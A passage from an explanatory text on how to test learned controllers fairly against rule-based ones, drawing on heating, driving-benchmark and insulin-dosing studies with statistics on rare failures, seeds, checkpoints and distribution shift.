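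It isn't clear how often this happens, because the paper doesn't say when the rule counts a zone as unoccupied. In the occupancy schedule, at least 20% of the occupants are present at every hour. If the rule treats the quietest period, from 8:00 to 17:00, as unoccupied, the energy-saving setpoints apply for 37.5% of the day and could explain most of the violations. If it waits until a zone is completely empty, those setpoints never apply, and the whole 46.6% comes from normal operation. Counting violations only during occupied hours, or using a wider band for an empty home as in the Brussels house, would avoid the problem.

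Having more zones also inflates the rate. If each of eight zones were independently outside its band 5% of the time, at least one would be outside 34% of the time. The 46.6% therefore isn't comparable with a rate from a single-zone house.

The study also reports a safety certificate for PPO, based on estimates of how strongly the temperatures and the policy can react to small changes. The certificate is for a different policy, which the researchers retrained with 99% of the reward weight on comfort. That policy kept every zone within the band all year, but the paper doesn't report its energy use, so we can't assume that one controller offers both the certificate and the 2.4% saving. All the measures reported for a learned controller should come from the same trained policy.

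### No collisions, but more violations

*Geometric Distributional Control* (Wu, 2026) tests controllers in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on two road grids with traffic lights. The harder grid also has bottlenecks and very slow detours. Wu's method, GDC, learns which actions make progress along the route and executes only those that pass explicit safety checks. Each controller drove 100 trips per grid, except SAC, which drove 90 on the easier grid.

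| Grid | Controller | Trips completed | Collisions | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Rule | 99% | 0 | 0.133 |
| Easier | PPO | 97% | 0 | 0.013 |
| Easier | SAC | 100% | 0 | 0.018 |
| Easier | GDC | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Harder | Rule | 91% | 0 | 0.148 |
| Harder | PPO | 81% | 0 | 0.013 |
| Harder | SAC | 79% | 0 | 0.027 |
| Harder | GDC | 100% | 0 | 0 |

None of the controllers had a collision, not even a deliberately weak program that accelerated, braked and changed lanes partly at random. This suggests that collisions are very unlikely in this test whichever controller is driving, so the collision count is of little use for comparing their safety.

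The mean violation does differ between them, and is more than ten times as large for the rule as for PPO. The limits cover speed, acceleration, lane changes and the gap to the car in front, which must be at least 2.5 metres plus the distance covered in 0.8 seconds. At 11 metres per second, that is about 11 metres. Driving too close is a plausible warning sign of future collisions, but driving slightly over the speed limit is less worrying. Wu combines violations of all the limits into one number and doesn't say which limits the rule broke. Ji and colleagues define the constrained problem with a separate safety cost and limit for each constraint, which would show where the rule's violations came from.

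PPO's lower violation also came with fewer completed trips. On the harder grid, it covered 96.5% of the route on average but failed to reach the destination on 19 trips out of 100, while the rule failed on nine. On the easier grid, SAC completed at least as many trips as the rule and had a much smaller mean violation.

### Driving scores that multiply progress by penalties

Driving benchmarks often combine progress and safety in one composite score. In CARLA, an open driving simulator, the driving score is

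$$\text{DS} = \text{RC} \times \prod_j p_j$$

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and each infraction contributes a factor $p_j$ below 1. If a collision has a factor of 0.65, a car that finishes the route after one collision scores 65. So does a car that drives perfectly and stops 65% of the way along. The score therefore sets an exchange rate between distance and collisions, much as a penalty weight does between energy and discomfort.

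The same failure rate lowers the driving score more on longer routes because the penalties multiply. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a driver that handles 84% of dangerous situations correctly, on routes with 90 such situations, where each failure multiplies the score by 0.65. It averaged 14 infractions per route and a score of 0.6 out of 100. On routes with ten situations, the same driver would average about 56. Driving scores therefore can't be compared across routes of different lengths.

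A change that makes a car safer can lower its driving score. While developing their planner, CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues gave it a wider view of the road and let it choose its own lanes. Its vehicle-collision figure fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but it sometimes took the wrong turn, so route completion fell from 94% to 63% and the driving score from 41 to 31. The researchers kept the change because it let the car avoid collisions it previously couldn't see coming, and longer training recovered much of the lost route completion.

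In the final CARLA results, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73 and completed its routes in full, while CaRL scored 64 and completed 82%. PlanT, a planner trained to imitate PDM-Lite, scored two points less than CaRL. Despite their similar scores, CaRL and PlanT behaved very differently. PlanT completed 96% of its routes but hit vehicles and pedestrians more often than CaRL.

nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded city traffic, uses a different formula:

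$$S = \Big(\prod_k g_k\Big)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The terms $s_j$ score progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort, with weights $w_j$. The factors $g_k$ can reduce a scenario's whole score to zero for a serious at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area or driving the wrong way. The benchmark then averages the scores over many short scenarios. On the widely used Val14 set of 1,118 scenarios, a collision that takes one scenario from 100 to zero lowers the average by only 0.09 points, which slightly smoother or faster driving in the other scenarios can offset.

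*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, alongside a partly learned one and picks the better proposal at each step. A separate check rejects any proposal that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and the car brakes hard if both are rejected.

| Planner | Composite score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
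| PDM-Closed | 92.18 | 25 |
| Combined, without the check | 92.82 | 40 |
| Combined, with the check | 94.18 | 16 |

Without the check, the combined system had 60% more collisions than PDM-Closed but still had a higher composite score. The number of scenarios with a score of zero rose only from 35 to 38, presumably because the system had fewer failures of other kinds. Someone choosing by composite score alone would replace PDM-Closed with a system that collides more often. With the check, the system did better than PDM-Closed on both collisions and composite score.

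### Learned planners beside a rule

PDM-Closed is a strong baseline. At each step it creates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates them, and picks the one with the best score. Jaeger and colleagues used Val14, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, to compare PDM-Closed with CaRL and two planners trained by imitation. Higher is better in every column of this table.

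| Planner | Type | Composite score | Collision score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule | 92.1 | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 97.1 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 93.1 | 85.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 76.1 | 95.2 | 77.2 |

CaRL made slightly more progress than the rule-based PDM-Closed, but its collision score was 0.8 points worse. CaRL fell 2.9 points short of a perfect collision score and PDM-Closed fell 2.1 points short, so CaRL's shortfall was about 38% larger. Of the two imitation planners, PlanTF has the better collision score but the lower composite score.

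Reinforcement-learning planners have since beaten the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on the composite score. A version of CaRL trained on twice as much data scored 93.1, and GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself, scored 93.8. These totals alone don't show whether either planner collides less often than PDM-Closed.

The benchmark may also favor the rule-based planner. PDM-Closed chooses its paths with a copy of the benchmark's own metric, as *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out. The surrounding cars also follow the simple car-following model that PDM-Closed extends. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars driven by a learned model, the composite scores of rule-based planners fell and those of learned planners rose. *CarPlanner* (2025), which also compares a planner trained by reinforcement learning with PDM-Closed, reports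 the collision, time-to-collision, drivable-area and progress parts of the score separately, so readers can see which part accounts for a difference.

### What counts as a collision

A collision rate reported separately from reward still depends on how the benchmark detects collisions. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* compares a hand-designed planner with the one in UniAD, a learned driving system, on recorded drives. On a strict collision test, the hand-designed planner collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%. On a coarser test, the order reversed, and the rates were 0.75% for the hand-designed planner and 0.28% for UniAD's. A reader can't tell which planner is safer without knowing which test a paper used.

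Collision counts can also include collisions that no planner could have avoided. Le Large and colleagues found ten of these among the 16 that remained in their full system. Five scenarios began during or just before an unavoidable collision, and five involved objects that were false or unstable detections in the recording. If the same ten are in PDM-Closed's count of 25, the avoidable collisions fell from 15 to 6, a reduction of 60% instead of the 36% calculated from the raw counts.

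Distance matters too, because a car that drives further has more chances to hit something. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a correction step to a learned planner called VAD. Collisions on 220 routes fell from 117 to 97, or 17%, but the car travelled about 21% further. Per kilometre, collisions fell from 8.19 to 5.62, or 31%. A rate per kilometre can still mislead when the car makes little progress. Without the term that rewards progress, the car had fewer collisions per kilometre but made much less headway along its routes.

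## Running enough trials to see rare failures

A safety measure is only useful if the test runs long enough for failures to occur. A controller that fails in one run out of 450 will usually complete 20 runs without failing, so a 20-run test usually can't distinguish it from a controller that never fails. Fox and colleagues point out that researchers typically test learned controllers on only a handful of rollouts. Their 2020 insulin study used an unusually large test, so it can show what smaller tests miss.

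### 90,000 simulated days of insulin dosing

The study simulates 30 patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) whose meals vary at random in number, time and size. It compares the patient-tuned PID loop with two learned controllers, and none of the three receives meal announcements. One learned controller, also used in the earlier comparison, trained from scratch on 6,000 simulated days per patient. The other, the transferred controller, started from a policy trained on a different patient in the same age group and then trained for 1,000 days on the new one.

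The researchers trained each learned controller three times per patient, using a different random seed each time. They then ran 100 ten-day rollouts of each trained policy, each with its own seed for the meals and sensor noise. This adds up to 9,000 rollouts per method, or nearly 250 years of simulated time. A catastrophic failure again means that glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. Real failure rates would probably be lower, because real patients would eat in response to low glucose and the simulated patients never do.

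| Controller | Median risk | Failures in 9,000 rollouts | Failure rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 11 | 0.12% | 0.06–0.22% |
| Learned, transferred | 6.83 | 20 | 0.22% | 0.14–0.34% |
| Learned from scratch | 6.50 | 6 | 0.07% | 0.02–0.15% |

The paper gives a count only for the transferred controller, and the other two are calculated from the rounded rates. The intervals assume that all rollouts are independent.

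The transferred controller had a lower median risk than PID but nearly twice as many catastrophic failures, whereas the controller trained from scratch did better than PID on both measures. The transferred controller also spent less time than PID with glucose below 70 mg/dL (a median of 1.04% against 1.98%), so someone who looked only at the risk score and the time spent low would have judged it safer than PID.

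The median can't show this difference because it is the middle value of 9,000 results, and making 20 of the worst results even worse doesn't change it. Almost half of the rollouts could end in disaster without changing the median.

An average would help less than one might expect. The reward at each step is minus the risk, which depends on the glucose level $b$:

$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\,\big[3.5506\,\big((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2$$

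Fox and colleagues print the brackets and the first constant slightly differently, but this version gives the risk of 25 they state at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. At 5 mg/dL the risk is about 670. If each failed rollout averaged that much over its ten days, the transferred controller's nine extra failures would add $9 \times 670 / 9{,}000$, or about 0.7, to its average risk. That is only about a third of its 2-point advantage in median risk, so lower risk on ordinary days could easily outweigh the extra failures.

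The 0.07% rate of catastrophic failure covers only low glucose, so it leaves out one adolescent whom the controller did not treat. This patient can go ten days without insulin and stay below 1,000 mg/dL, the upper limit at which the training penalty applies. The controller trained from scratch learned to give the patient no insulin, and the patient's glucose was too high 97% of the time. A tester should define failure to include both high and low glucose.

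### Whether 20 failures are really more than 11

Both controllers ran the same number of rollouts, so if their true failure rates were equal, each of the 31 failures would be equally likely to come from either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 would then occur about 15% of the time. This two-sided p-value is too high to rule out chance, so the data are only weak evidence that the transferred controller is more dangerous than PID.

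The controller trained from scratch failed 6 times and PID failed 11 times, for which the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.33. The evidence that this controller is safer than PID is therefore weaker than the evidence that the transferred controller is less safe than PID. The clearest difference is between the two learned controllers, with 6 failures for the one trained from scratch and 20 for the transferred one (p-value about 0.01).

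A tester can work out beforehand how many rollouts a comparison needs. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of rollouts per controller that gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 0.22% and 0.12%, $n$ is about 27,000, three times as many as Fox and colleagues ran. With 9,000, they had a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of this size. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed.

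### What a clean record rules out

When the researchers looked at only the first five test seeds, the transferred controller had no failures. That subset still contains 450 rollouts (30 patients, three training seeds and five test seeds), or more than 12 years of data. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ rollouts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on the rate:

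$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n rollouts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 450 clean rollouts, that limit is 0.67%, three times the 0.22% rate that the full test later found. If the true rate is 0.22%, a test of 450 rollouts has about a 37% chance of missing the problem completely.

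A tester would need about 2,500 rollouts without a failure to show that a controller fails less often than PID did in this study. With meal announcements, neither PID nor the learned controller failed in 9,000 rollouts, but by the same rule their true failure rates could still be as high as 0.03% per ten days, or roughly 1% a year.

Fox and colleagues saw five failures with three-day rollouts and 20 with ten-day rollouts, and they conclude that longer rollouts have a higher failure rate. Most of the difference arises because longer rollouts contain more days. If the three-day test also used 9,000 rollouts, it had 1.9 failures per 10,000 days (five in 27,000), compared with 2.2 for the ten-day test (20 in 90,000). Stating the rate per day avoids this confusion, although a short rollout can still miss problems that take a week to develop.

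Not all later insulin studies have tested on this scale. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, evaluated a learned controller for 14 days per simulated adult. Even with ten adults, that is 140 days, in which a controller with the failure rate of Fox's PID loop would have about a 2% chance of failing. The meals were also the same every day, so the 14 days were far from 14 independent tests. The study can show that its controller reduced the average share of time spent below 70 mg/dL from 21.8% under its PID loop to 8.8%, but it can't show much about rare failures.

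### Failures that come in clusters

The calculations above treat the 9,000 rollouts as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. One adult repeatedly had the highest failure rate across experiments, and Fox and colleagues list four patients as especially prone to failure. Some training runs also produce worse policies than others. If all 20 failures had come from a single patient and training seed, they would be evidence of one bad policy out of 90. Fox and colleagues don't report how the failures were distributed.

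Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size. For $K$ groups of $m$ rollouts each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Here the groups are the 90 trained policies, with 100 rollouts each. If $\rho$ were just 0.02, the 9,000 rollouts would be worth about 3,000 independent ones. Running each policy for longer would help only up to a point, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $K/\rho$, which is 4,500 in this example. The 27,000 independent rollouts in the power calculation would then be out of reach without more patients or more training runs.

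Further testing of these 90 policies on these 30 patients is enough to learn how those policies perform on those patients, but anyone who plans to treat other patients, each with a newly trained policy, needs results from more patients and more training runs.

### Which version of the policy to test

A learned controller changes throughout training, so somebody has to decide which saved version, or *checkpoint*, goes into the final test. Fox and colleagues ran each controller on ten days of validation data after every 20 days of training, and compared three ways of using the results:

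| How they chose the checkpoint | Test rollouts that ended in failure |
|---|---|
| Last one saved | Almost half |
| Lowest validation risk | Nearly a fifth |
| Lowest validation risk, after discarding any that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL | 0.07% |

All three rows use the same algorithm and training runs. Reporting only the last checkpoint would have made reinforcement learning look hopeless for this task.

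Ten days is far too short to measure a failure rate of 0.07%, but the screen still worked well, probably because it looks for near misses. Glucose must pass through 30 mg/dL on its way down to 5, and it probably reaches 30 much more often. Near misses therefore alert the tester long before there are enough failures to measure their rate.

The researchers chose the PID baseline's settings by risk alone and report no such screen for them. A fair comparison would apply the same screen to PID, which might have removed some of its 11 failures.

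The transferred controller's results show why the risk score is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. Before any training on the new patient, the controller had no failures, but its median risk was 10.31, worse than PID's. Its failure rate was 0.5% after 100 days of training and 0.22% by the end, when its median risk was 6.83. Training on each patient lowered the risk score but introduced failures. Fox and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the dosing too aggressive, and they acknowledge that their selection procedure doesn't minimise the failure rate.

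They also tried choosing among the three training runs for each patient, again using validation data. This lowered the transferred controller's failure rate from 0.22% to 0.13%, and the other learned controller's from 0.07% to zero. Selecting the best of several training runs is reasonable, since an operator would do the same. But this leaves only 3,000 rollouts per method, and a controller with a true failure rate of 0.07% would still have a 13% chance of showing no failures in that many.

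As with tuning a rule, the final test needs fresh seeds. With up to 300 checkpoints to choose from, some will do well on a ten-day validation run by luck, so the selected checkpoint's validation score will usually overstate how well it performs.

### Good and bad training runs

Differences between training runs and differences between test conditions need different remedies. Suppose a tester trains $S$ policies and runs each of them $R$ times under independent conditions. The variance of the overall average is

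$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{SR}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between policies and $\sigma^2_{\text{test}}$ is the variance between runs of the same policy. More test runs shrink only the part that contains $R$. A hand-designed rule has no training seed, so for a rule with fixed settings only the test conditions vary.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, show how much training runs can differ. In one of their tasks, a simulated quadrotor flies a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. In another, a vehicle follows a winding path without leaving its lane. In both tasks, the path to follow crosses the limit by design. The researchers trained each algorithm with ten seeds and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes with no violation.

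| Task and algorithm | All episodes | Interquartile mean of seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, SAC with a heavy penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Lane-keeping, SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% |

The *interquartile mean* leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the seeds and averages the rest. Researchers like it because a few extreme results don't distort it, but in a safety test those results may be the important ones.

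The paper doesn't list results for individual seeds, but CPO's quadrotor figures fit a split of seven policies that were safe in every episode and three that were never safe. That split gives 70% overall, and dropping the two best and two worst policies leaves five at 100% and one at 0%, which average 83.3%. SAC-Lagrangian's lane-keeping figures fit a similar split, with three safe policies and seven unsafe ones.

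In that pattern, each trained CPO policy either looks safe or breaks the limit on every flight, so none is safe 70% of the time. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 69% to 71%, but the interval that Yun and colleagues report for the interquartile mean, calculated from the ten seeds, runs from 33% to 100%.

Bad training runs are also easy to miss. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the learning algorithm DQN performed very badly on one simple task in about 5% of training runs. Ten runs will miss a 5% problem about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On another task, a few of the trained policies jumped off a cliff at the start of every episode. The paper argues that discarding such runs as outliers just ignores the algorithm's shortcomings, and that the interquartile mean,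 which drops the top and bottom quarters of results, is better suited to averaging over many tasks.

Reporting the worst seed avoids hiding these runs, but the worst of 30 seeds will usually be worse than the worst of three, so papers must also report the number of seeds. The worst seed matters less when an operator can test a policy before installing it, because ten episodes would be enough to reject one that always breaks the limit. It matters most where people will train new policies repeatedly and can't test each one at length, as with a separate insulin controller for every patient.

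A short check before installation will often miss moderately unsafe policies. Yun and colleagues chose each checkpoint using ten episodes. A policy that breaks the limit in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing ten without breaking it.

### Giving both controllers the same conditions

If the learned controller happens to get milder weather than the rule, part of the difference in their scores is luck. Testing both with the same test seeds removes much of it. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the effect on the variance of the estimated difference $\hat{\Delta}$ between two alternatives $A$ and $B$, each run on $n$ seeds:

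$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}_{\text{paired}}) = \text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}_{\text{independent}}) - \frac{2}{n}\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

If both alternatives do badly on the same seeds, the covariance is positive and pairing makes the estimate more precise. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs. In Sharma's test, which compared two tax policies in a simulated economy using 22 seeds, one measure of inequality fell by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded an increase. If the alternatives tend to do badly on opposite seeds, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

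When two controllers are tested under the same conditions, only the trials where one fails and the other succeeds help show which fails less often. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two controllers for a simulated two-armed robot on the same 1,000 episodes. The old controller failed in 14.4% of episodes and the new one in 13.3%. Treating these results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.48. But the new controller succeeded in 19 episodes where the old one failed, and failed in only eight where the old one succeeded. McNemar's test, which treats those 27 episodes as tosses of a fair coin, gives a p-value of 0.052.

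The same idea could change how we read the insulin results. Suppose PID and the transferred controller had faced identical meals and sensor noise. If they never failed on the same rollout, the comparison would still be 20 failures for the transferred controller against 11 for PID, with a p-value of 0.15. But if the transferred controller had failed on all 11 rollouts where PID failed, plus nine more, the comparison would be nine unshared failures against zero, with a p-value of 0.004. Fox and colleagues don't report the overlap, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Publishing the outcome for each test seed would show it and take almost no extra work.

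Running two controllers with the same seed doesn't always give them the same conditions. A simulator usually draws its random numbers in order, so if one controller causes an extra random event, every later event in that run gets a different number. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies paired runs of language-model agents, describes a remedy that ties each draw to a particular event. For example, dinner on the fourth day would then be the same size for both controllers, whatever happened earlier.

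### Intervals from resampling

Test results are often lopsided, with many good rollouts and a few terrible ones, so formulas based on the bell curve may not suit them. The *bootstrap* does not assume a particular shape. In the version *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes, a tester with $n$ results draws $n$ of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. The tester repeats this 10,000 times and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The range of the remaining averages is a 95% interval. For paired tests, the tester draws whole pairs and averages the differences.

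The tester should also keep related results together when resampling. A study by He and colleagues tested two controllers for a simulated robot arm from 2,000 starting positions, three times each, across 40 tasks. The new controller's failure rate was 0.47 percentage points lower. When they resampled starting positions, the interval for this improvement was 0.12 to 0.82 points. When they resampled whole tasks, it widened to 0.07 to 0.98. For the insulin study, this would mean resampling whole patients, along with all their training runs.

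*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. The bootstrap can only reuse results that the test has already produced, so if a test contains no failures, every resample also contains none, and the interval for the failure rate is exactly zero to zero. In that case the tester should use the rule of three.

A confidence interval for the average also doesn't show how much individual policies vary. It gets narrower as the tester adds training runs, even if one policy in ten is terrible. A *tolerance interval* is meant to contain a stated share of the policies, such as 90%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing as the sample grows.

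### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. In tests by He and colleagues, a learned controller for a four-legged robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs on uneven ground. Ordinary testing would take around 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

They used *importance sampling* instead, which tests difficult conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let $P(s)$ be how often condition $s$ occurs in normal use and $q(s)$ how often it occurs in the test. Each failure then counts with a weight of $P(s)/q(s)$:

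$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

For example, suppose rough ground makes up 1% of normal use but half of a 1,000-run test. Each failure on rough ground then has a weight of 0.02. If there are 20 such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is $20 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$, or 0.04%. At that rate, an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would average 0.4 failures and would probably have none.

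To decide which ground was difficult, He and colleagues trained a separate network to predict failures. From about 120,000 weighted runs per controller, they estimated that their improved controller failed 1.5 times in 10,000, compared with 3.6 for the old one. The improvement wasn't uniform. In paired runs of the deliberately difficult test, the new controller succeeded in 681 where the old one had failed, but failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded.

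The method depends on knowing how often each condition occurs in real use. It also works poorly if the risk predictor overlooks a type of failure, because the test will then rarely include the conditions that cause it, and any failure there will carry a very large weight. Most tests will miss these failures and give a failure rate that is too low, while a few will include one and give a rate that is far too high. In tests on a physical robot arm, the uneven weights reduced the effective sample size from 50 trials to about 12.

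This is a particular concern when comparing a learned controller with a rule. A predictor trained on the learned controller's failures will be good at finding those, but the rule may fail under different conditions. The estimate of the rule's failure rate would then be much less reliable, and might be too low because the test missed those conditions. Each controller should have its own search, with a predictor trained on the same number of runs.

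*Splitting* is another approach, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies it to failures in networks, but it would also suit the insulin simulator. The tester runs the simulation until glucose falls below 50 mg/dL, saves the complete state at that moment, and starts new runs from the saved states with fresh random numbers. The runs that reach 30 mg/dL provide the starting points for the next stage, and so on down to 5. With $M$ runs at each stage, of which $S_k$ reach the next level, the estimated failure rate is

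$$\hat{p} = \prod_k \frac{S_k}{M}$$

If 20% of runs reach 50, 10% of those continue to 30, and 10% of those continue to 5, the failure rate is 0.2%. With 1,000 runs per stage, the tester would see 100 or more runs reach the next level at every stage, compared with about six failures in 3,000 ordinary rollouts. Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and the failures must build up gradually. It would help less with a collision that happens without warning.

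Two 2026 papers extend these methods. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* combines importance sampling with a search that adapts as it finds dangerous starting conditions, and certifies a limit on the failure probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues) estimates the rates of events as rare as one in a billion in language models. Those events come from randomness in the model's own actions, but Fox and colleagues turned off their controllers' random choices for testing, so the randomness in their tests came from meals and sensors.

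A tester can also search for the worst case by using an optimiser to choose the weather, traffic or meals that do the most damage. This *adversarial testing* can find, in a few hundred runs, a fault that random testing would take years to find. But it doesn't show how often the fault would occur in normal use, because the optimiser doesn't account for how likely each condition is. Finding more failures in the learned controller also doesn't show that it is less safe than the rule-based one, unless the tester searched just as hard for failures in both.

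## Testing under changed conditions and on real equipment

A failure rate measured in rollouts applies only to the conditions of those rollouts, however many are run. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it later works in, such as a colder winter, a worn pump or a patient who responds more strongly to insulin. It can make violations far more common while barely changing the return.

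Suppose a heating controller keeps a room's daily low an average of 1 °C above the lower limit, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the lows are normally distributed, the room falls below the limit on about 2.3% of days. If the sensor then drifts and reads 0.5 °C too high, the whole house runs 0.5 °C cooler, and the room falls below the limit on 16% of days. Heating use falls by about 3% if the house is usually 15 °C warmer than the air outside. A return that counts only energy therefore improves slightly, while safety gets much worse.

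Energy use depends on the average temperature, whereas violations depend on the few days closest to the limit. Training can make violations more likely. Keeping a margin above the limit uses energy, so a controller that trains long enough with accurate sensors learns to keep that margin small.

Other changes mainly affect the return. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes chillers that lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up. The plant then uses more electricity but can still keep the water cold enough while it has spare capacity. In simulation, a tester can look for both kinds of effect by changing one condition at a time in increasing steps and recording each controller's return and safety cost separately.

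### What a fixed rule avoids

A hand-written rule has no training data, and its response to new conditions is easy to work out. A thermostat still turns the heating on when a room is five degrees colder than ever before, while a neural network's output at that temperature depends on how it extrapolates. A PI loop's integral term also corrects a lasting disturbance without any information about its cause, as long as the equipment has spare capacity.

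But the numbers in a rule suit some conditions better than others. The autoscaler target, for example, worked for steady traffic and failed in bursts. The same is true of the fitted model in model predictive control. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted their model of the Brussels house to two weeks of data, and its typical error in room temperature rose from 0.14 °C over those two weeks to 0.25 °C over the next two.

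A faulty sensor in one of the cooling plants shows how a rule and a learned controller can differ. The chilled water had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). The chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water at 43 °F, which was safe but wasted energy. The learned controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F.

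If a technician later recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a policy that kept using 47 °F would send out water two degrees too warm, while a rule with a fixed setting of 45 °F would still meet the limit. This would be luck, since a sensor error in the opposite direction would have put the rule over the limit from the start. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, which gives it a chance to adapt but doesn't protect it on the day of the change.

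### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how distribution shift affects controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals every five minutes for simulated people with diabetes. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits on three types of patient (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it without further training on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. Each test lasted seven days.

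Time in range is the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index resembles the risk score in Fox and colleagues' study but uses a different scale. The figures are averages over all patient types and age groups.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk, training patients | Risk, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
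| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The targets were at least 80% time in range and a risk below 5. PCPO failed to meet them even on the patients it trained on. The other seven algorithms met both targets on their training patients but neither on unseen patients, where their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points.

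Time in range and risk worsened at different rates. CPO and CUP lost similar amounts of time in range, but CPO's risk rose by 40% and CUP's by 80%. CUP had the lowest risk on the training patients, while CPO had the lowest on the unseen ones. With only three training seeds, the order of the leading algorithms is uncertain, but a tester should not assume that the safest controller in training will remain the safest elsewhere. The study reports these clinical measures instead of returns, so its results don't show how fast returns fell.

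Part of the gap might also exist because the nine unseen patients are harder to treat. PCPO performed about the same on both groups, which hints that the unseen patients are not much harder, but such a poor controller may do badly on anyone. A better check would be to run a fixed rule with the same settings on both groups. If its results were also worse on the unseen patients, some of the learned controllers' decline would come from the patients' difficulty and not from a failure to generalise.

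Kwon and colleagues' "rule-based" comparator is a set of overrides applied to the learned policies, not a stand-alone controller. The study therefore doesn't show whether a PID loop or a standard dosing formula would have been safer on new patients. Training on one patient is also a severe test, and a policy trained on many might lose less on new patients.

### Predicting the effect of a dose

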